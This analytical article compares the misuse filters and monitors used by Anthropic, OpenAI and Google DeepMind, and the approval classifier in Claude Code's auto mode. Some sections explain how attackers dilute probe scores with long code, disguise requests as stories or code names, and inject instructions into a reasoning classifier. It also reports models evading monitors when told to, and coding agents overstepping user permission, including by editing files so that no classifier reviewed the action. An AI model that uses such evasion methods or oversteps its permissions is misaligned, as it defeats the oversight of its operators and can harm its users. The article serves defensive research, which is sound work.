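Anthropic had seen smaller faults of this kind before. During the 2025 tests, one report looked like a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced it to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One of the lessons Cunningham and colleagues drew from deployment was likewise that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure can work as well as a jailbreak. Anthropic's disclosure also describes an incident in which a few contractors obtained an access key that gave them unrestricted conversations with a model called Mythos Preview, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary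 on the disclosure. Mowshowitz shares Anthropic's main worry about the 133 million exchanges, which is that similar mistakes may exist elsewhere. He thinks anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers would quite likely have gone around them.

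## OpenAI's topic filter and Safety Reasoner

OpenAI also filters dangerous requests in two stages. The first stage detects only whether a message is about a sensitive topic, such as biology or self-harm, not whether it is an attempt at misuse. Flagged messages, most of them harmless, go to a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner, which compares them with a written policy and decides how the system should respond. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) lists GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent among the products that use this arrangement.

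ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate software for its user. Its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, describes how the filter works for biology. A fast classifier checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. If it detects biology, a reasoning model assigns the response to a category in a taxonomy of biological threats. The most serious category is help with making weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use. The next is "high risk dual use" help, such as practical assistance with modifying a virus, which could serve vaccine research as well as an attack. The lowest category is general scientific explanation. The category determines whether the user may see the response, so a student who asks how viruses enter cells would trigger the classifier but should still get an answer.

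### Detecting a topic instead of harm

Labeling a message as biology or not biology takes little expertise, so OpenAI could test its topic classifier on synthetic labels, while biology experts had to label every test example for the reasoning model. OpenAI can also keep the same topic classifier if it decides to forbid help with some laboratory technique, because questions about the technique already count as biology. A first stage trained to detect harm, like the one in Anthropic's cascade, might let those questions through as harmless until someone retrained it.

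Some disguises also fail against a topic classifier. Presenting a request as a lesson or a research project, as in the DrAttack prompts described earlier, hides the intent but not the subject. To get past the classifier, an attacker has to hide the subject in both the request and the answer, perhaps with code names or an encoding.

The drawback is that a topic can be common even where harm is rare. Let q be the share of traffic that concerns biology, r the classifier's recall for biology and P its precision. The classifier correctly flags a share q × r of the traffic, and these messages make up a fraction P of everything it flags. The escalated share is therefore

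e = q × r / P

OpenAI chose a threshold that gave at least 95% recall. On a sample meant to resemble real traffic, the classifier had 96.0% recall and 73.7% precision, which makes e about 1.3 times q. If 3% of messages concerned biology (an invented figure), the classifier would escalate 3.9% of messages. Even a perfect topic classifier would escalate 3%, while a perfect harm detector would escalate only the harmful messages, perhaps one in 10,000.

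Real harm detectors are far from perfect. The first stages of Anthropic's two cascades escalated about 10% and 5.5% of traffic, so a topic classifier may well escalate less when the topic is rare. When the topic is common, it saves little computation. The staff of a drug company might discuss biology all day, and the second stage would then have to check nearly everything. Cybersecurity probably raises the same problem on a larger scale, because so much ordinary programming involves passwords, permissions and bugs.

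A topic score also can't contribute much to the final verdict, because a high score for biology is very weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic's production system averages the scores of its two stages, but here the reasoning model has to separate harmful from harmless biology on its own.

### A policy the model reads each time

OpenAI's older classifiers, including those it offers developers through its Moderation API, learn from thousands of labelled examples. People label the examples according to a policy, but the classifiers aren't given the policy and have to infer it from the examples. OpenAI points out that changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier.

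Safety Reasoner takes a policy and a piece of content as input, and labels the content under that policy. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Safety Reasoner earned a reward when its label matched the judgement of human experts. OpenAI says this taught the model to reason from the policy to the label.

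Suppose a gaming forum bans posts about cheating and later decides to allow them for single-player games. The moderators would have to relabel old posts and retrain a traditional classifier. If they used a model that reads the policy, they could add a sentence to the policy, and the new rule would apply to the next post.

When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns which risks turn up in practice. Changing the policy takes almost no work, but OpenAI must run a reasoning model for every check. Anthropic can also change its filters by editing their constitution, but it must then retrain them. This retraining accounts for most of the computation its filters need, and each check takes little.

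### Computation and delay

OpenAI says safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total computation in some launches before October 2025. Anthropic measures overhead relative to the computation needed to run the model alone. On that scale, OpenAI's figure is 19% (0.16 divided by 0.84), compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first filters and about 1% for their successors. The comparison is rough because 16% is a maximum and OpenAI doesn't specify which launches reached it. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos step by step while a model generates them, which may take much more computation than checking text.

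OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously so that users get the answer without waiting for its verdict. The system intervenes later if Safety Reasoner finds a problem.

With GPT-5, the delay can depend on the user. In products that developers build on the model, OpenAI may hold back output to users it has already flagged until the monitor clears it. In other cases, the monitor may run while the model writes and interrupt it if something harmful appears. This puts most of the delay on the users who seem most likely to be dangerous, though some of them will be biologists doing unusual but legitimate work.

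OpenAI acknowledges that people using ChatGPT agent could briefly see forbidden biological information in a summary of the agent's reasoning, even if the system then blocks the final answer. The company considers the risk limited because it doubts these summaries would be detailed enough to act on.

### Testing gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which work in the same way as Safety Reasoner. Anyone can download them and supply a policy. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares them with Safety Reasoner, gpt-5-thinking (the reasoning version of GPT-5) and the general-purpose gpt-oss models that the company built them from.

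In OpenAI's internal test, each model received several policies at once and had to label every item under all of them. An item counted as wrong if any of its labels was wrong. The other two tests used public datasets, a moderation set that OpenAI released in 2022 and ToxicChat, a collection of requests to an open-source chatbot. For these two tests, the report gives F1 scores, which are the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

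| Model | Correct under all policies | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Accuracy of around 50% reflects a strict scoring rule, which counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with unrelated errors, would get all five right for only 47% of items. OpenAI gives neither the number of policies nor the number of items, so small differences are hard to interpret. With 1,000 items, each score would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the smaller safeguard model's lead of 0.4 points over gpt-5-thinking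 could easily be due to chance.

The extra training had a much larger effect, raising the bigger model's score by 13.8 points and the smaller one's by 11.5. The smaller model with the training scored well above the bigger one without it, so practice at applying policies evidently mattered more than size. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with OpenAI's own policies and labels, because the same training added only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public data, and gpt-5-thinking beat both safeguard models on ToxicChat.

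None of these tests includes a small trained classifier, the comparison an operator would most want. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be worthwhile for more complex risks. This fits Anthropic's finding that its trained classifiers beat a larger model that it had only prompted to reason. But OpenAI also recommends the reasoning models for highly nuanced subjects that small classifiers handle badly, and it isn't obvious how a "complex" risk differs from a "nuanced" subject. The number of labelled examples is probably a better guide to which to use, since OpenAI recommends reasoning models when a risk is new or developers have too few examples to train a classifier.

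A model that follows a written policy may also follow instructions hidden in the content it is judging. In one of the report's tests, a system message told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition held, and a user then tried to make it say the phrase anyway. The smaller safeguard model resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model it was based on. For the larger pair, the figures were 73% and 78%. OpenAI ran this test in a chat setting, for which it doesn't recommend the safeguard models, so the results don't show how often a hostile post could determine its own label. They are still a bad sign for a model that has to read hostile text. A classifier that only outputs a score can't obey an instruction to say something else, though it may still be easy to fool.

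Developers can read the model's reasoning, which should help them see why it blocked something. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

### Recall and precision of the two stages

For the biology filter in ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published separate results for each stage.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
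|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Separate dangerous help from other biology | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The product of the two recalls, 80%, is not a reliable estimate of the share of dangerous exchanges that the system catches. The classifier's 96.0% is its recall for biology in general, and its recall for dangerous biology could be different. A request for help with a pathogen may be easier to recognise than a passing remark about a houseplant, unless an attacker has disguised the request. The monitor's 83.8% comes from a deliberately hard test, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases of dual-use research. The monitor would probably do better on a cruder attack.

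The reasoning monitor's precision is even harder to apply to real traffic, because it depends on the mix of examples in the test. The two figures would imply that the monitor wrongly flagged 46% of the harmless examples if half the test examples were dangerous, or 15% if a quarter were. Either rate would be too high for everyday biology questions, but OpenAI chose many of these examples because they were borderline.

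OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch more of the dangerous exchanges, and that the system will sometimes block safe uses. During testing, 16 people with doctorates relevant to biosafety reported 25 cases in which the agent seemed needlessly cautious in a safe conversation about biology. The rate of such cases can't be calculated without the total number of safe conversations they held.

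OpenAI kept both stages for GPT-5. It reprinted the same four figures in the GPT-5 system card without repeating the tests. Outside testers did, however, attack the new model with monitors in place.

### The monitors of 2026

OpenAI later extended the design to cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for what the company calls "High" cyber capability. By September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the same two-stage monitor covered cyberattacks as well as biological and chemical weapons.

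The first stage is still a topic filter, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it now uses an updated version of the older topic classifier alongside activation classifiers, which are similar to Anthropic's probe. The system escalates a message if any classifier flags it. If two classifiers each missed 4% of relevant messages and their misses were unrelated, only 0.16% would get past both. The classifiers probably share some weaknesses, so the gain will be smaller. Escalating on any flag also sends more false alarms to the second stage, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard that blocks responses in the high-risk parts of the taxonomy.

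For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has added a first stage in which another set of activation classifiers, first used with GPT-5.6, monitors for signs that the model may be about to produce something harmful. When they find such signs, the system stops sending text to the user during a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A harm detector suits this job better than a topic filter because pausing only the few answers that look dangerous will affect hardly anyone, whereas pausing every answer about biology or computer security would annoy many people. Like other probes, these classifiers need separate training and tuning for each model.

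Some evidence on wrongly blocked users comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards active, on requests that a model should refuse and on benign ones. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 4.7% of the benign ones, up from 1%. These figures include both the model's own refusals and blocks by the monitors, so readers can't tell which of the two became stricter.

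A separate monitor watches for misalignment, in which the model oversteps its instructions, such as by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It examines the model's reasoning and actions asynchronously while the agent works, and it can pause or end the conversation. OpenAI concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through the developer interface, it can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work, because nothing links the requests into one conversation. Another weakness is that it relies on the model's written reasoning. In tests, Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to do so.

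### Should the answering model apply the policy itself?

All these monitors are separate from the model that writes the answer. The alternative, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment, is to teach that model the safety policies and have it reason about them before it responds. OpenAI reports that this works significantly better than its earlier safety training methods.

There is a good case for relying on the answering model itself. It has already processed the whole conversation, so a second model doesn't have to read it again. It can also give a safe, general answer to a dangerous question, where a monitor can often only block. And models have become much better at responding safely. On a test of severe biological requests, GPT-5.5 responded safely 95.8% of the time without monitors, and GPT-6 Astra did so 99.8% of the time. At that rate, it's reasonable to question whether monitors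 are worth the computation they use.

The usual reply is that a separate check fails independently. An attacker who gets a harmful answer from the model has also defeated the reasoning meant to prevent it, but a monitor with its own training may still flag the answer. Suppose 8% of expert attacks succeed against the model and the monitor misses 20% of harmful answers. If the failures are unrelated, 1.6% of the attacks get past both. If the monitor misses exactly the answers that the best attacks produce, the figure could be as high as 8%, in which case the monitor would stop none of the attacks that succeed against the model.

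Tests of GPT-5 partly support the reply. In one, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours on the model and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. Testers on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan produced 277 reports in 28,367 attempts. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the reports and found that the monitor would have blocked 58, while the other two were not real breaches. The monitor therefore missed no real breaches in the reviewed sample, but "would have blocked" suggests that OpenAI assessed these answers afterwards. If so, the attackers never learned that the monitor had caught them and had no reason to try disguising their requests differently.

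OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, a better view of the defences by sharing the monitor's design, its reasoning and the content policy. The institute's testers found several jailbreaks that overcame GPT-5's refusals without making the model less capable. The monitor flagged the resulting answers for all but one jailbreak, which evaded every layer of defence. OpenAI was still working on a fix when it published the system card.

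OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" the safeguards. This should help against jailbreaks, but it can't help with gaps in the policy. In 2025 the company used the same taxonomy of biological threats to train its models and to build its monitors. If the taxonomy wrongly classed some kind of help as low-risk, the model would provide it and the monitor would allow it.

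Monitors can also keep a record of failed attempts, which is useful whether or not they are independent. Gray Swan's testers found that the system blocked them about once every four messages. One jailbreak beat every layer, but OpenAI says that an ordinary user developing it would have set off numerous flags and eventually lost the account. An attacker could start again with a new account, so this slows a determined person down more than it stops them.

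## Google DeepMind's activation probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind uses activation probes to catch people seeking Gemini's help with cyberattacks. A probe learns from a fixed set of examples and can fail on messages that look different, a problem called distribution shift. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts could miss nearly every attack in very long ones.

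Google DeepMind chose cyberattacks as a hard test for its probes because an attacker's request can look almost the same as a defender's, and both look somewhat like ordinary programming.

### Earlier evidence from a Llama model

The case for putting a probe in front of a language model predates the Gemini study. In 2025, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The probes were meant to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could cause serious harm. These include both a patient asking about medication and a criminal asking how to launder money, so the probes are more like OpenAI's topic filter than a misuse detector.

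The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the training examples, and they tested the probes on 6,461 texts from six other datasets. Given a random high-stakes text and a random low-stakes one, the best probes scored the high-stakes text higher more than 91% of the time on average. They did about as well as medium-sized language models, with roughly a millionth of the computation. However, GPT-4o also labelled the test texts, and the researchers discarded any that it marked as ambiguous, which made the test easier.

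At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models were accurate enough to block users on their own. At false positive rates of 20 to 40%, the probes caught far more high-stakes texts, so the researchers recommended using them as a first filter.

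They paired the probe with a language model by sending the model the texts on which the probe was least certain, then averaging the two scores. When the second stage was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sending it 40% of the texts worked as well as running it on all of them. No pair beat the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B with a carefully written prompt, but some came close with much less computation.

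The way they chose uncertain texts wouldn't work on real traffic, though. They picked the texts with scores closest to the median, which made sense because half of the test texts were high-stakes, so the median fell between the two groups. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, the median would be the score of an ordinary message, and the language model would be given ordinary messages to check.

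The researchers also wrote prompts to fool their best probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery because the question mentioned emergency exit doors. A request for advice on harassing people got a lower score when it followed a request for a travel itinerary. A longer innocent passage can make a harmful request even harder to detect.

### How a long prompt hides a short attack

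The simplest probe gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. Suppose it gives each token of a 200-token request for help with a cyberattack a score of +8 and each token of ordinary code a score of −2, and it flags any prompt with an average above zero. With 200 tokens of code attached, the average is

(200 × 8 − 200 × 2) / 400 = +3

and the probe flags the prompt. With 999,800 tokens of code, about as much as Gemini can read at once, the average is

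(200 × 8 − 999,800 × 2) / 1,000,000 = −1.998

which is almost the same as for code with no attack in it. In fact, 800 tokens of code would be enough to bring the average down to zero.

An attention probe tries to avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that matter. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, a small neural network first turns the activations at token j into a shorter list of numbers, yⱼ. The probe then computes

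score = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ) (v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)

where the learned list v determines each token's score and the learned list q determines its weight. Each pair of q and v is a "head", and the probe adds up the results from several heads.

This works well for short prompts. If each harmful token in the example has about 148 times the weight of a code token, the 200 harmful tokens make up more than 99% of the weight in the 400-token prompt, and the score is +7.9. In the million-token prompt they make up only 2.9%, and the score falls to −1.7. The harmful tokens would need a far higher weight relative to the code tokens to outweigh that much code, and training a probe only on short prompts doesn't push it to learn such weights.

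An alternative is to use the highest score anywhere in the prompt, which extra code can't lower, but longer prompts then have more chances to cause a false alarm. If each position in harmless code independently had a one in ten million chance of crossing the threshold, the probe would flag 0.01% of 1,000-token prompts and 9.5% of million-token prompts.

### The probes and their training

Kramár and colleagues tested several ways of balancing these two errors. One of these, MultiMax, keeps the heads of an attention probe but takes each head's highest token score instead of a weighted average. Their preferred design, the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, computes the weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and then takes the highest average. This prevents code elsewhere in the prompt from diluting a harmful passage, and gives a single odd token less influence than it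 would have in MultiMax.

Google DeepMind's researchers also used AlphaEvolve, the company's system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score best. It produced about 2,500 probe designs, and the best resembled MultiMax with extra components.

These probes all read activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, while Anthropic's probe reads every layer. They check the user's input but not the model's answer. The training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 harmless prompts and 41 attacks spread over several conversation turns. For nearly every design, the team trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one that did best on separate validation data.

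Another remedy is to train an attention probe on long prompts as well. This made training cost 22 times as much, because activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the memory of the company's accelerator chips.

### Error rates under different kinds of shift

Kramár and colleagues made the long test prompts by surrounding short requests with whole software projects. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn attacks were synthetic conversations that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. The team made the known jailbreaks by applying publicly available methods to its short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro also disguised each short attack as part of a story, and another model checked that the disguised version still led to a harmful answer.

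The table gives error rates in percent. The three Gemini models are prompted to detect cyber misuse, and every other row is a probe.

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.6 | 2.04 |
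| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 13.4 | 20.8 | 10.6 | 33.9 | 2.21 |
| Attention, with long training prompts | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 29.3 | 3.3 | 35.5 | 2.38 |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | 0.1 | 1.7 | 4.8 | 32.0 | 11.3 | 27.6 | 2.53 |
| Ten-token windows (preferred) | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 | 2.64 |
| Attention, short training prompts only | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 | 3.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7 | 0.2 | 55.4 | 27.4 | 10.6 | 41.8 | 3.71 |
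| MultiMax | 0.3 | 7.8 | 0.4 | 30.5 | 5.2 | 44.8 | 5.35 |
| Linear, plain average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.5 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 | 8.63 |

The long-prompt results match the arithmetic above. The plain average missed 99.1% of long attacks, compared with 13.7% of short ones. The attention probe trained on short prompts did little better. The two probes that rely on a single peak, MultiMax and the moving average, missed hardly any long attacks but raised many false alarms on long code. The ten-token windows kept both kinds of error low without any long training prompts. AlphaEvolve's design did too, though the search that produced it scored candidates on long prompts.

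A language model can also miss a short attack in a long prompt. Flash Lite, the smallest of the three models, missed more than half of the attacks in long prompts.

Changing the probe's design helped much less with the other kinds of shift. The preferred probe missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks as Flash, perhaps because it had only 41 such attacks to learn from. It also missed about twice as many story attacks, although it caught more of the known jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. Their final test allowed their own attacker only one attempt per request, because giving it ten turns to learn from its failures had worked no better than ten fresh attempts.

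The moving-average probe seems to handle conversations and stories best, but it flagged 75% of harmless conversations about security. The paper doesn't give the size of that test set, but every percentage reported for it is consistent with 61 conversations. If so, the preferred probe flagged 7 and Flash flagged 12, too few to establish which is better.

The weighted error combines these rates with those for short attacks and short harmless security questions. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts most because nearly all traffic is harmless. The paper gives it a weight of 50, compared with 5 for a missed attack and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question. However, the published totals match a weight of 2 for missed attacks. With the stated weight of 5, Flash's error would be about 3.1% and the preferred probe's about 4.2%, so the probe would be somewhat further behind than in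 the published totals.

The best probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and the differences among those probes are within the noise. Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of their windowed probe outperforms all the language models, but its error in their results is 2.50%, which is worse than both Flash and Pro.

### Passing uncertain prompts to Flash

Kramár and colleagues paired the probe with Flash by setting two thresholds on the probe's score, as in Chow's reject option. The probe alone allows or flags prompts whose scores fall outside the two thresholds, and Flash decides the rest.

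To choose the limits, the researchers started with every prompt going to Flash, then reassigned prompts with the most extreme scores to the probe, starting where this added the least error per Flash call avoided. Reassigning prompts sometimes reduced the error, because the probe was right about some that Flash got wrong.

Together, the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. If 8% of prompts had gone to Flash at random, the pair's error would have been about 2.59%, barely below the probe's 2.64%. The improvement depends on the probe's mistakes falling mainly in the middle of its range, where Flash can correct them. Sending Flash more prompts than the best setting did made the pair worse.

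The paper gives the share of prompts that go to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. If those prompts were of average length, the pair would use between one twelfth and one thirty-third as much computation as Flash alone, not one fiftieth. The figures could still be consistent if Flash received mostly short prompts, because the test set includes some prompts of nearly a million tokens. The error estimates are also uncertain, because most of the confidence intervals overlap and the team found the best settings by trying many limits and plotting the results on the test data. The pair clearly used far less computation than Flash, but it may not have been more accurate.

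The more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro gave worse results than Flash as the second stage at every level of cost, even though the team counted Pro's reasoning tokens as free. Pro raised fewer false alarms than Flash but missed more attacks. The team tried eight other detection prompts, and none reduced both kinds of error, so a better prompt may be hard to find.

### Dependence on the host model

Because a probe works with only one model, Google has to train a new one for each new Gemini, but the designs carry over more easily. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models, for twelve unrelated tasks such as recognising political news. AlphaEvolve's designs again did well, but so did the ordinary attention probe, since these tasks involved no shift to long prompts.

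Training a new probe takes little computation, but testing it takes much more. The short training prompts contain at most a few tens of millions of tokens. The 812 long harmless prompts in the test set contain more than 700 million, and the new host model must process all of them to produce the activations. A separate language model needs no retraining when Google changes the model it guards, although Google would still want to test whether the separate model catches attacks on the new host.

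A probe also depends on how well its host understands the text. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that humour sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request, possibly because the host had misread the user's intent. This dependence can also help the defender. If an attacker writes a request in a cipher, the host must decode it to give a useful answer, and the decoded meaning may show up in its activations. Kramár and colleagues cite research that found probes defend against cipher attacks better than language models do.

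Unlike OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, a probe produces a score without an explanation. An operator can check which tokens scored highest, as the Llama researchers did for a request that mentioned laundering money. With the ten-token design, an operator could find the exact passage that triggered the flag, which would help with a million-token prompt. But a reviewer can't tell from a high score which rule the request broke or whether the user had a good reason for asking. Like OpenAI's older classifiers, a probe also needs retraining whenever the policy changes.

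### Probes in live Gemini products

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues wrote that Google had deployed misuse probes in public versions of Gemini, and that their findings had informed the deployment. They don't disclose which design Google chose or how often it blocks users. Used alone, their preferred probe flagged 0.7% of harmless coding prompts, while Anthropic's production system refuses 0.05% of all traffic. The two measurements cover different dangers, but a probe that flags 0.7% of harmless prompts would need either a higher threshold or a second stage before it could block users.

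Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers safeguards that act while the model runs, as well as monitoring and account enforcement after launch. It separately evaluates how much misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist jailbreaks. Both evaluations include cybersecurity.

Security professionals are the people most likely to suffer from false alarms. The preferred probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, and Flash flagged 14.1%. If someone asked 50 such questions a day, the probe would block about three and Flash about seven. Google avoided this problem for some of these users by releasing Gemini 4 Argon to trusted cyber defenders first, without its cyber guardrails, and said that developers, businesses and consumers would get the model later (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). To prevent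 misuse by the defenders, Google has to rely more on its decision about whom to trust and less on a classifier.

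## Claude Code's automatic approval of agent actions

The misuse filters at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google screen for dangerous content. A coding agent needs a different kind of check, because most of the harmful actions it can take would be fine if the user had asked for them. For example, an agent might delete a folder by accident or because the user told it to.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the user's computer through tool calls, which are structured requests to read or edit a file, run a command or contact a website. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier answers in the user's place, deciding before each risky action whether the user authorised it.

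Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains why the company introduced automatic approval. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and after enough prompts people stop paying attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the prompts by switching off all the checks or by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach, but a sandbox needs configuring for every new capability. In incidents from Anthropic's internal log, one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another tried to restructure a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent was trying to help but went further than the user wanted.

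### Permission instead of content

A filter trained on dangerous content is of little use for approving agent actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) kept each operation the same and changed only the evidence that somebody permitted it. For example, an active delegation might permit a refund in one version of a scenario, and somebody has revoked that delegation in another. Qwen3Guard, a guard model that sorts text by type of harm, allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two models that judged the operations against an authorisation policy, Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, got all 160 right.

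Language models can evidently apply a permission that someone has written down, but users seldom write one down, so the agent has to infer how far the request extends. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that held junk and an old file with the only copy of the production passwords. Each task came in two versions, identical except that one stated what the user consented to. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios when that statement was missing (probably 13 of 76, judging by the reported p-value) and in none when it was included.

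Qu and colleagues turned off the permission checks, so their figure measures how often there was something for a check to catch. A classifier that reads the same vague request has to make the same inference as the agent.

### Three tiers

Auto mode lets some tool calls run without sending them to the classifier. Tools on a fixed safe list, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately because they can't change anything. Commands that the user has already approved with a standing rule also run immediately, although auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code. Edits to files inside the project folder skip the classifier too, because the user can review and undo them with version control. All other calls go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project.

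The safe list and the exemption for project edits are free and cause no delay. However, the first stage of a cascade should err towards flagging, and these two don't. If the exemption lets a harmful edit through, nothing corrects it.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this happened often in a stress test. They asked Claude Code to do administrative jobs such as cancelling old computing tasks or deleting stale files from storage. When the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited the file in which the system kept its records. This had the same effect, but no classifier reviewed it. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits exempt from review, and 51 of those affected things the user hadn't authorised the agent to touch.

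The test made the problem look more common than it probably is, because Ji and colleagues had put the record files inside the project folder and some of the expected commands weren't available. In ordinary programming, an edit to source code does nothing until somebody runs the code. The exemption is harder to defend for projects whose files directly control servers or data. Anthropic's current documentation lists some protected files, and edits to these go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project.

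### One model with two instructions

The classifier uses the same model in two stages. In March 2026 the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5. The prompt contains a set of rules, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the first stage, the prompt ends with an instruction to err on the side of blocking and to answer with a single token, yes or no. If the answer is to block, the second stage uses the same prompt but ends it with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding.

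The two stages therefore use the same size of model but differ in how much it writes. The first stage of Anthropic's misuse filter, by contrast, is a tiny probe. A probe or a small model would take less compute here too, but results from Jing and colleagues give some reason to think it would make too many mistakes. On 1,215 requests governed by formal access rules, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time, while the smaller Qwen3.5-9B was right 69.4% of the time and approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. The larger model also reasoned before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

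Because both stages use the same model, prompt caching lets the second stage reuse the already processed transcript, so it needs little extra computation. With the 10,000-token transcript and 300 tokens of reasoning from the earlier example, the system processes about 10,300 tokens for an escalated action instead of 20,300.

As in that example, skipping the reasoning saves only about 3% of the computation. If the system could reuse the cached transcript from its previous check, so that only 500 tokens were new each time, the saving would rise to about a third. The first stage reduces waiting time by a much larger proportion. If the reasoning takes six seconds and only 8.5% of actions need it (the share of harmless calls that the first stage flags), the average wait for reasoning falls to about half a second.

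Anthropic has given no measurements of the delay. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, says only that the mode may slightly affect token use, cost and latency.

### What reasoning gains and loses

In March 2026, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees; 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged afterwards; and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of them disguised.

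| | Real calls wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of stage one's flags that stage two clears | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The second stage cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, clearing about 95% of the false alarms. It also clears some correct flags. Stage one catches 93.4% of the overeager actions and the two stages together catch 83%, so stage two lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that stage one flagged. As in any cascade of this kind, the second stage can add misses but can't remove them.

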